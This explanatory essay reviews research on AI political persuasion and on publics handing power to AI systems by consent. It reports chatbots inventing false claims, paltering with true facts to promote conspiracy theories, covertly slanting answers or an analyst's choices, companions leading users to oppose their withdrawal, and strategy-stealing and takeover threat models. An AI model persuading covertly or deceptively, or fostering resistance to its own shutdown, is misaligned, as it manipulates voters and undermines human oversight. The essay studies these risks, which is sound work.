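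The experiments provide less evidence about seductive persuasion. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7. Information therefore seems to explain more of the AI's advantage than warmth does. But these were short typed conversations between strangers, and the water campaigner had eight months to make people like her in person. The 2026 paper cites a study in which nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. This is some evidence against the persuasive power of rapport, but not against that of a long acquaintance.

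Personalizing messages has made surprisingly little difference. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals and untailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. In the larger 2025 study, the models could use participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and some also used details such as age and party. Personalization added only 0.4 points on average.

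*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is more favourable to targeting, noting that it has worked in several settings. Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment doesn't rule out a benefit either. A chatbot that didn't personalize its arguments did about as well as one that did, but the estimate was imprecise enough that personalization could have accounted for more than half of the effect. For now, though, a list of facts about water would probably be nearly as effective at winning a widower's vote as a message that used his grief.

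### Whether persuasive conversations are accurate

Most of what the AI systems told people was true. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were also mostly accurate, but those that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stay factual.

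Unfortunately, changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The table gives results from four comparisons in the 2025 study.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade, in freely available models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
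| Training those models to copy earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to concentrate on facts also made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Waldron reports that David Rand, who worked on both papers published in December 2025, suspects that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

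This doesn't show that the false claims made the conversations persuasive. The model told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not find that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive after they controlled for the total number of claims. They think inaccuracy is more likely to be a side effect of trying to persuade. But the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that AIs are equally persuasive when lying or telling the truth, which this comparison can't establish.

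Listeners seem to be poor at telling false claims from true ones. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Persuaders therefore get little credit for being honest, though they also seem to gain little from lying if they have enough true things to say.

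A campaign that uses such a system can't easily claim to tell no lies. In the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified in 2025, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The system may not be lying if it has no beliefs, and the campaign's managers may not know which claims are false. But if they know the error rate and send the claims out anyway, they are at best guilty of what Saul calls negligent falsehood.

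### Persuaders who must tell the truth

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conspiracy theories to study how much influence a persuader loses by telling the truth. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they felt unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. The researchers had the theories from the first three of the four experiments fact-checked, and 91 per cent were false.

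When the AI was free to lie, it was about equally persuasive arguing for a theory and against one. The standard version of GPT-4o increased belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and reduced belief by 12.9 points when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues then told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but increased belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one.

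Part of that fall came from conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory but didn't really try to. This happened in about 15 per cent of them, and the AI often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Participants in those conversations came to believe the theory much less. In the rest, the AI's effect was 64 per cent as large as it had been without the instruction.

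It could do this because true facts can support a false conclusion. When it was instructed to tell the truth, only about 6 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 23 per cent before. Costello and colleagues think it picked out suggestive facts, left out their context, or put true statements side by side so that they implied something false. They call this *paltering*, and it is the same kind of deception as the doctor's true answer to the dying woman.

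This weakens the result as support for the argument. The AI, as instructed, made people more confident in theories that were usually false, so the experiment can't show how far a campaign could move people without deceiving them.

The experiment suggests that how much a rule against false statements would restrain a campaigner depends on the evidence for her conclusion. If nearly all the evidence is against it, as with most conspiracy theories, she will be considerably less persuasive if she can't make things up. If plenty of true evidence supports it, she may be just as persuasive under the rule, as the AI almost was when it argued against the theories. Harmful policies usually have some real benefits, as the manager's plan would have mended the pipes, so the rule would probably restrain the promoter of a bad policy less than the promoter of a hoax.

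A model's unwillingness to mislead may be a more effective restraint. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and participants' belief fell by 14.0 points even when the model was instructed to increase it. The other three models promoted the theories. Claude Opus 4.6 increased belief by 23.2 points with 41 per cent of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro increased it by 16.1 points with 89 per cent false. The models differ in many other ways, but the one that invented more was not always more persuasive.

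Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a conversation in which the AI admitted misleading them and rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But this kind of correction needs false claims to rebut, and a misleading selection of true claims gives a fact-checker nothing to mark as false. Correcting it is harder because someone has to know what is missing and explain why it matters.

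### From paid conversations to votes

All of these AI experiments paid participants and gave them someone to talk to. Many voters would delete a message from a campaign's chatbot or never start the conversation. In the 2026 study, political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time for an unpaid person to discuss policy with a stranger. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic payment, so they didn't have to keep talking, but they had already signed up to do a survey.

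The persuader also faced no opponent in the conversation. In a real campaign, a voter who heard the case for the water plan might then hear the case against it from her sister. Costello and colleagues' corrections suggest that a good reply can undo a lot of persuasion. If the other side can't afford to reply, or the voter never hears the reply, the experiments may resemble a real campaign more closely than they seem to.

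People who change their opinion may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with real British petitions. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues summarise it as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act politically. Costello and colleagues found a similar gap. Three of their newer models increased people's belief in conspiracy theories but had little effect on whether people said they would post in support of them. However, people might be more careful in public than in a secret ballot, and voting for a proposal takes no extra effort for someone already at the polling station. Only experiments during real campaigns can measure the effect on votes.

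Finally, the accuracy ratings don't measure whether people were informed fairly. Fact-checkers in these studies rated each claim separately, so a conversation about leaking pipes could get a perfect score without mentioning the aquifer. To find out whether the water campaigner had misled anyone, an experiment would have to ask voters what they believed about the aquifer as well as how they meant to vote.

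## Whether persuasion changes real elections

A campaign that changes the minds of one in five people it talks to may still have almost no effect on an election. It first has to get people to talk to it and pay attention. They then have to keep their new opinion until polling day, despite the other side's efforts to win them back, and vote accordingly.

### From a conversation to a result

The losses at these steps compound. The table shows how, using only illustrative numbers, for an invented campaign that texts voters and invites them to discuss a proposal with an AI.

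| Step | Share who get this far | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who can vote | | 1,000,000 |
| The campaign has their number | 60% | 600,000 |
| They have the conversation | 2% | 12,000 |
| They were going to vote No | 50% | 6,000 |
| The conversation changes their minds | 20% | 1,200 |
| The new opinion lasts until polling day | One third | 400 |
| They vote | 75% | 300 |
| The other side doesn't win them back | Two thirds | 200 |

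The campaign gains 200 votes, or about one in every 3,750 cast if three-quarters of the electorate votes. Those votes come from No, so the gap between the two sides changes by 400.

A more persuasive AI would hardly help the campaign. Even if it changed the mind of every opponent it talked to, the campaign would gain only 1,000 votes. With the original AI, the campaign would gain 4,000 votes if 40 per cent of the people it texted had the conversation, and 12,000, or 1.6 per cent of all votes cast, if it also held the conversations so close to the election that nobody's new opinion had time to fade.

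Some campaigns already work much like this one. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes candidates in the American midterm elections who used language models to text voters, including a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so the number of voters willing to talk is likely to limit a campaign before the number of persuaders does.

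Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the difficult one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, report that Americans and Britons judge political outreach more harshly if it tries to persuade them or if an AI does it. Charm may therefore help get people to listen, an effect that paid experiments can't measure. People came to hear the water campaigner because they enjoyed her company, and few people would read a text message for that reason.

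The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. According to Simon, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign that needed 20,000 more voters would pay about $1 million to $1.5 million instead of $2 million. Chen and colleagues also compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three policy issues and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

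The later steps are uncertain too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that close to a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but some effects fade much faster. David Rand, who worked on the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote, and about one in 25 in the United States. He cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes" (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points in some cases. Persuasion can therefore lead to action, though signing a petition is easier than remembering, several weeks later, why one had decided to vote differently.

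### Field experiments on campaigns

Field experiments measure the combined effect of every step from a campaign's attempt to reach voters to how they vote. Researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign will visit, phone or write to, and later compare them with voters the campaign left alone. The comparison includes people who don't open the door or who throw the leaflet away.

In the largest review of field experiments on campaign persuasion, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017, in print 2018), Kalla and Broockman argue that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found an average effect of about zero across 40 earlier experiments. They then ran nine more, which gave them about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact, and the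 average was again zero.

The researchers found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. Campaigns could also persuade people long before an election, but this effect appeared only when it was measured straight away, and it had faded by polling day.

Careful targeting can win a campaign more votes. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a summary for campaigners, describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. Those voters stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, past experience and intuition.

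A party might lose votes if it stopped campaigning, even if the average effect found in experiments is zero. The experiments mostly measure what one more visit or leaflet does to voters who are already hearing from both sides. If one side stopped campaigning, the other side's visits might start to work. The water referendum was closer to that situation, because the engineers had published their reports but couldn't afford a speaker.

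General elections are also unusually hard to influence, because most voters can learn what they want to know from the party names on the ballot. Kalla and Broockman contrast them with primaries and ballot measures, where voters don't have that guide and campaigns have had more success. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton studied a political committee that mailed its recommendations on ballot initiatives to households in randomly chosen Oregon precincts in 2008. They found that the mailings changed how people voted, and estimated that two initiatives would have passed if the committee hadn't campaigned against them. The water referendum was also a ballot measure.

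Later research on advertising has mostly supported the pessimistic view. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The average effects were small and didn't vary much with the message, the sender or the audience.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to persuade them to start a conversation. If it slipped political arguments into its ordinary answers, it could avoid the biggest loss in the table. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility in a field experiment posted in November 2026. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

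1. People in the first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view they had held at the start, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.
2. People in the second group used an unmodified chatbot.
3. People in the third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

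Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it were 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the covert argument would have moved people by 1 point and the open conversation by about 11. On a question with only two possible answers, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

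Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong argument against the fear that a slanted chatbot could quietly change a country's political views within a few weeks, but a weaker one against the risk from a campaigner whom people choose to listen to.

The open conversation probably had more effect mainly because it contained more persuasion. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up economic policy, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may hardly mention it in eight weeks. It also couldn't say too much without revealing that it was trying to persuade. In the survey experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and an open persuader can make dozens in one conversation.

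A shopping experiment suggests that persuaders are less effective when they have to be subtle. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly marked one product in five as sponsored and had a chatbot promote the sponsored ones. More than half of participants chose a sponsored product, even when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored product, about twice the share expected by chance.

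Being open about trying to persuade people doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that represented a campaign for some policy. The same chatbot was less persuasive when participants learned that it was trying to persuade them. So of two persuaders who make identical arguments, the one who hides her purpose probably does better. In practice their arguments are rarely identical, because the open one can talk about her subject for as long as people will listen.

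Timing may also have favoured the open conversation. It came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so if Kalla measured opinions soon afterwards, its effect had little time to fade. Some participants may have adjusted their answers slightly because they could see the conversation's purpose.

The true covert effect could be zero or a few times larger than the measured 0.034, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near 0.36. If the three groups were about equal, each had just over 1,000 people, and a simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise.

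The experiment left several possibilities untested. The chatbot argued against opinions people already had, so the results may reveal little about voters who have never thought about an issue. Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might rely on the same assistant. A chatbot has a far better chance to persuade people who ask it how they should vote than people who happen to mention the economy. A company could also slant its chatbot for all its users, so that friends who discussed politics would hear the same arguments from each other.

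### The case for scepticism

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda assume. He reasons that our ancestors would have stopped listening to others if listening had usually harmed them, so human communication could survive only if people could protect themselves from bad information. Mercier calls this ability *open vigilance*. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and wishes them well. He thinks that propaganda and advertising mostly fail, and that when they succeed, they usually tell people what they already wanted to hear.

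Vigilant people can still be persuaded, because they also need to learn from each other. Mercier's theory therefore fits the experiments in which chatbots changed minds by giving evidence. It fits less well with the finding that participants could barely tell which of the chatbots' claims were false, because people can check a claim against what they already believe only if they know something about the subject. Most voters know from experience that the pipes leak, but few have any idea how fast an aquifer refills. The campaigner also told them what they wanted to hear, so even on Mercier's view she had chosen a subject on which she was likely to persuade them.

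Simon reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He expects people to discount what a chatbot tells them, or avoid it, as they do with politicians and newspapers they distrust. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI didn't have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They also compare the fear of AI to earlier panics about new technology.

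Tadepalli (2026) argues most directly that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which came out eight days before Kalla's experiment. He accepts the studies in which AI systems beat expert human persuaders. But every campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, he says, so if it worked as well outside the studies, people should be able to see it working. He finds no evidence that it does.

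This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The invented campaign in the table has an AI that changes one opponent's mind in five, yet it gains only 200 votes in an electorate of a million, too few for anyone to notice in the result. We should expect to find no effect if AI systems are very good at persuading people who listen but most people don't listen, and also if the systems only seem persuasive to paid audiences. The difference matters because, under the first explanation, a campaign that found a way to hold people's attention could suddenly have a large effect.

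### The 2026 midterms

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. One of them, James Talarico, won in Texas after his opponent's campaign released an AI-generated video that showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

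Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. The research firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of their attention came from within their own circles. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, but it also targeted elections in Israel and France. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach people at all.

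These results count against the idea that a campaign can win an election just by producing enough AI content, but they don't test the second step of the argument very well. Many of the ads altered real photographs or showed scenes too absurd to believe, so voters may have seen them as manipulative, a problem an honest and likeable speaker doesn't have. The ads also weren't conversations, and nobody has reported how many votes the AI texting changed.

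Small effects are hard to detect in a landslide. The video may have reduced Talarico's margin, or increased it by annoying people, and researchers can't compare the result with the same election without the video. They also depend on social media companies for data and can't easily track private messages. CNA's experts warned that some foreign operations might come to light only later.

### Where small or hidden effects could matter

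In 1995 the people of Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6 per cent to 49.4, and about six voters in every thousand could have reversed the result by switching sides. An effect of 1 percentage point, Kalla's estimate, would be more than enough to reverse a result that close if most voters used the same slanted chatbot and it shifted their votes by that much. Small influences usually come from both sides, and rivals can buy similar technology, but this protects voters only if the rivals can reach them equally well. A company that owned a popular assistant could reach people who would never answer a text message.

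Long relationships are harder to study. In *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI is quietly manipulating our decisions"), the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding assistant to judge whether an advice programme for farmers worked. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the assistant would favour, and the analysts didn't know that it favoured either. The assistant had to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data, and give way if the evidence went against it.

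The analysts picked the assistant's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the assistant, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because a coin toss decided which option it favoured. Analysts who began with the opposite view changed their minds 60 per cent of the time. Afterwards, 52 per cent of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the assistant's, but it had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

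This seems to contradict Kalla's result, since both systems hid their purpose. But the analysts had asked for help with a decision they had to make at once, and many had no firm view about it beforehand. Kalla's participants already had an opinion on the policy and hadn't asked anyone to change it. People may resist arguments about politics and still accept an assistant's advice on a technical choice with political consequences. The researchers warn that they deliberately exaggerated the assistant's preferences, so its influence may be weaker in ordinary work. Its influence was also weaker on the final question of whether to expand the programme. When the assistant recommended expansion, 54 per cent of analysts favoured it, compared with 36 per cent when the assistant advised against it.

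A trusted adviser's influence might not show up in election data. Suppose a ministry's analysts rely on the same assistant to compare public control of the water supply with private management. If the assistant persuades them to measure the speed of repairs but not the level of the aquifer, the private plan will look better before the campaign begins. Both sides will then argue about figures that the assistant helped to choose. An experiment that randomly assigned voters to hear a campaigner would not detect the assistant's influence, because it had affected everyone's information equally.

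Simon's main worry, which election results also can't measure, is that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations could make people trust all of them less, even if it hardly changes how anyone votes. Ahmed adds that when people know fakes are common, they can dismiss real evidence as made up. That would have hurt the engineers more than the campaigner, because she needed voters to like her, while the engineers needed them to believe a report about water they couldn't see.

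## Handing power to AI systems by consent

A public could also hand power to an AI system gradually, rather than all at once as voters did with the company in the water referendum. A water authority might begin by using the system to forecast demand, then let it propose prices, and later let it set them unless an official objects. After ten years in which officials hardly ever object, parliament removes their veto. Finally, voters write the arrangement into the constitution by referendum. Voters or their representatives approve every step, and each step may make the supply more reliable. The country's water is then controlled by whoever can still change the system's instructions, perhaps the company that built it, or by the system itself if nobody can.

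### Barnes's early warning

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes wrote an early account of how AI persuasion could do lasting damage, and drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Like Mercier, she thought people had evolved to resist manipulation by strangers they don't trust, so she doubted that an AI could talk them into important actions in one short conversation. But friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that kind of influence takes more time than human persuaders have. An AI company could give everyone a companion or an assistant that was always available.

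Barnes estimated the chances that about $100 million of dedicated work could produce each of three kinds of system at least a year before AI systems could carry out long-term strategic plans. To count, a system had to have about an even chance of succeeding with a given person.

| System | What counts as success | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Someone who knows that the AI may be lying still trusts it over other sources for the next few days | 15% |
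| Companion | After some months, someone has an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Someone trusts its advice over their friends' on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

She called these numbers "very made-up".

An AI assistant could gain too much trust even from careful people. If it gives someone correct answers about trains and recipes, which she can check, she may start to believe it about things she can't check, such as which policy will protect an aquifer. Its record is good evidence that it knows a lot, but much weaker evidence that it will be impartial when its owner has something to gain.

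Barnes also thought it would be easier to train a system to persuade than to explain things correctly. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people for 30 million ten-minute conversations with the system, and after each one the participant could report whether they had changed their mind. Training a system to explain things correctly requires experts to check its explanations.

Barnes expected easier persuasion to favour ideologies that recruit aggressively and keep their members. At present, even a movement devoted to spreading itself loses many of its members' children. If a hypothetical movement keeps 60 per cent of each generation, only 13 per cent of its founders' great-great-grandchildren will belong to it. If AI tutors and companions raised that rate to 95 per cent, 81 per cent would belong. Parents in other groups would then have more reason to shut their children off from rival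 AI systems. Barnes thought this could lead to stable authoritarian rule, or to isolated groups that could hardly cooperate. But she guessed that the threat was about a tenth as large as the more familiar danger of AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes.

### Evidence since 2021

Short conversations with AI systems have changed opinions more than Barnes's doubts might suggest, but the effects have mostly faded, and nobody has shown that they decide elections. Personalization has so far added little, although Barnes thought that knowing a lot about someone would help a persuader.

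In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for things like work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

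Barnes had imagined companies fighting regulation by making users feel sorry for companions that were afraid of being shut down. In the real protest, users campaigned against the company, and many were angry mainly about losing a choice they had paid for, but they were still campaigning to keep an AI system running. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal.

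The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts, so it is hard to tell how many users felt this way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used a much larger collection and classed 6,262 posts, about 11 per cent of those it could classify, as concerning collective action such as petitions. The protesters didn't gain lasting control over the model. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets other software use its models.

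For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Some of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user left value judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some long exchanges, users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

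Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. This fits Barnes's worry that training AI systems on customers' approval will teach the systems to tell people what they want to hear. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what people did afterwards.

### Whether good values can copy a winning strategy

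If people with bad aims can use persuasive AI, people with good aims can use it too. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) discusses a general version of this argument. An *unaligned* AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could "steal" (copy) it closely enough to gain about as much influence.

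Christiano imagines a world where unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99. Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humanity would keep 99 per cent.

The assumption fails if people don't try to compete. In a discussion of his essay, Christiano said he was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

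The assumption can also fail when one side fears disaster more than the other. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives an example, adapted here to two countries. Country A values winning a contest at 3, a victory for country B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each can gamble in turn, with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If neither gambles, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

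If A gambles, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If it waits, B will gamble, since 60 per cent is better than an even chance, and A can expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A gets 2 by surrendering, so it surrenders. A's voters might calmly approve this, although B's readiness to risk disaster works much like a threat.

Defenders of the assumption reply that this contest isn't zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss isn't always the other's gain. But they think the competition for long-run resources will be close to zero-sum once people can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, and that copying will then mostly work.

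In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed other ways good values might lose to rivals. He mentioned briefly that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. Copying a rival's methods doesn't remove this disadvantage. Two movements could use the same AI, spend the same money and be equally honest, but one that promises to run the water supply for people may still win more support than one that asks them to go to meetings about it. An agreement to stop competing wouldn't help much either. Both sides in an arms race may be glad to stop, but a movement that is winning because people find its values attractive has little reason to.

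### From a small advantage to a permanent loss

The more persuasive side doesn't necessarily win everyone over. Suppose that each year 3 per cent of people who want to keep human control change their minds, and so do 2 per cent of people who want to give it up. Support for giving it up will settle at 60 per cent, where equal numbers switch each way, because 2 per cent of 60 equals 3 per cent of 40. The other side will still have 40 per cent of the public and could recover by finding better arguments.

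The loss is larger if the advantage compounds, for example because new supporters recruit others. If a movement has one supporter for every 99 opponents, and this ratio grows by 5 per cent a year, the movement will include half the population after about 94 years. At 10 per cent, it will take about 48 years. This assumes that the opponents don't find an effective reply for decades.

A small advantage, or none at all, may also be enough if one victory is final. Suppose a country votes every year on whether to permanently transfer power to AI systems, and the proposal has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time. The chance that it passes at least once is 64 per cent over 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 92 per cent over 50, because people who want to keep control have to win every vote. This calculation treats the votes as independent, which may be too pessimistic, since a public that has rejected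 a plan five times may have become surer of its reasons.

The argument also assumes that people won't correct their mistake by thinking longer. If a case for handing over power sounds convincing at first but weaker after a month, waiting will protect them. It will protect them less if they spend the month discussing the plan with persuasive AI systems. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai worries that even AI systems meant to serve human values might corrupt those values by accident. Machine-learning systems tend to have problems in situations unlike those in their training, and Dai sees no reason to assume that human values are more robust.

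Carlsmith admits that his argument that good values could lose is a little too easy to make, because he can choose their rival from all possible values. Good values may spread more easily than many others. To show that the danger is real, someone would have to identify a harmful outlook that people are likely to encounter and explain why it would keep its advantage.

### What is different from an ordinary bad vote

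Voters can usually remove a bad government, but a transfer of power to an AI system can be permanent. A constitution can make it permanent, as in the water referendum, and so can a loss of skills. If the last engineers who know how to run the waterworks retire, parliament may still have a legal right to switch off the AI but be unable to use that right. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people, since someone with GPS doesn't need to navigate by the stars. But the skill matters if people would need it to take back control. They also cite Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people will become less able to steer the economy and culture as AI systems take over their roles.

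*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that humanity starts with all the power, so it can lose that power to AI systems only by giving some of it up irreversibly. If people don't want to give up power, doing so must be a mistake. Persuasion makes this kind of mistake harder to recognise, because it can change what people want.

The adviser may also have an interest in the decision. The campaigner worked for the manager, but voters could ask people who didn't. A voter who asks an assistant whether AI should control the water may be asking a product of the company that would get the contract. Even if the assistant has no ambitions of its own, its advice could be biased because the company instructed it to favour the plan, or trained it on the approval of users who like being told they can leave a problem to the AI.

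Someone who has relied on an assistant every day for years may trust it much as a client trusts a solicitor, a relationship in which courts readily suspect undue influence. Voters might also use the same assistant to summarise the engineers' report, check the campaign's claims and decide how to vote. If it favours the plan slightly each time, they will have met the same bias three times, though they may feel they have checked carefully. Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return, after which whoever controlled the persuasive systems could take over any attempt to make AI truthful. She thought people could avoid this if they came to trust truthful assistants first and used them to filter out manipulation.

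### Reasons to let people agree

People may be right to hand over some power. An AI system might predict droughts better than any official and never take bribes, and a voter who supports it for those reasons is being sensible. Carlsmith expects human workers to eventually become uncompetitive at almost every job, and he doesn't think restricting competition to keep them employed is the long-term answer. But he separates doing the work from choosing its aims. A country could let an AI run its waterworks while voters decide which districts should get water first in a drought.

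Making the transfer permanent is harder to justify. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI system will benefit a country by 10 units a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it will harm the country by 50 units a year. Over 30 years, a permanent transfer is worth 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 1,500 = 120 units on average, so voters might reasonably accept it if they have no better offer. If they could cancel after two bad years, the arrangement would be worth 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 100 = 260 units. Anyone who recommends a permanent transfer should therefore explain what permanence adds. For example, investors might pay for new pipes only if no later government can cancel the deal.

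Competition may protect voters from bad advice, but only if some of the rivals gain by pointing out the problem. If one company's assistant leaves out the aquifer, a rival's can mention it. Five AI companies bidding to run the water supply would criticise each other's systems, but all five would benefit if voters agreed that some AI should run it. Voters would need a capable adviser with nothing to gain from the decision, and they would have to listen to it even if they preferred a more flattering one.

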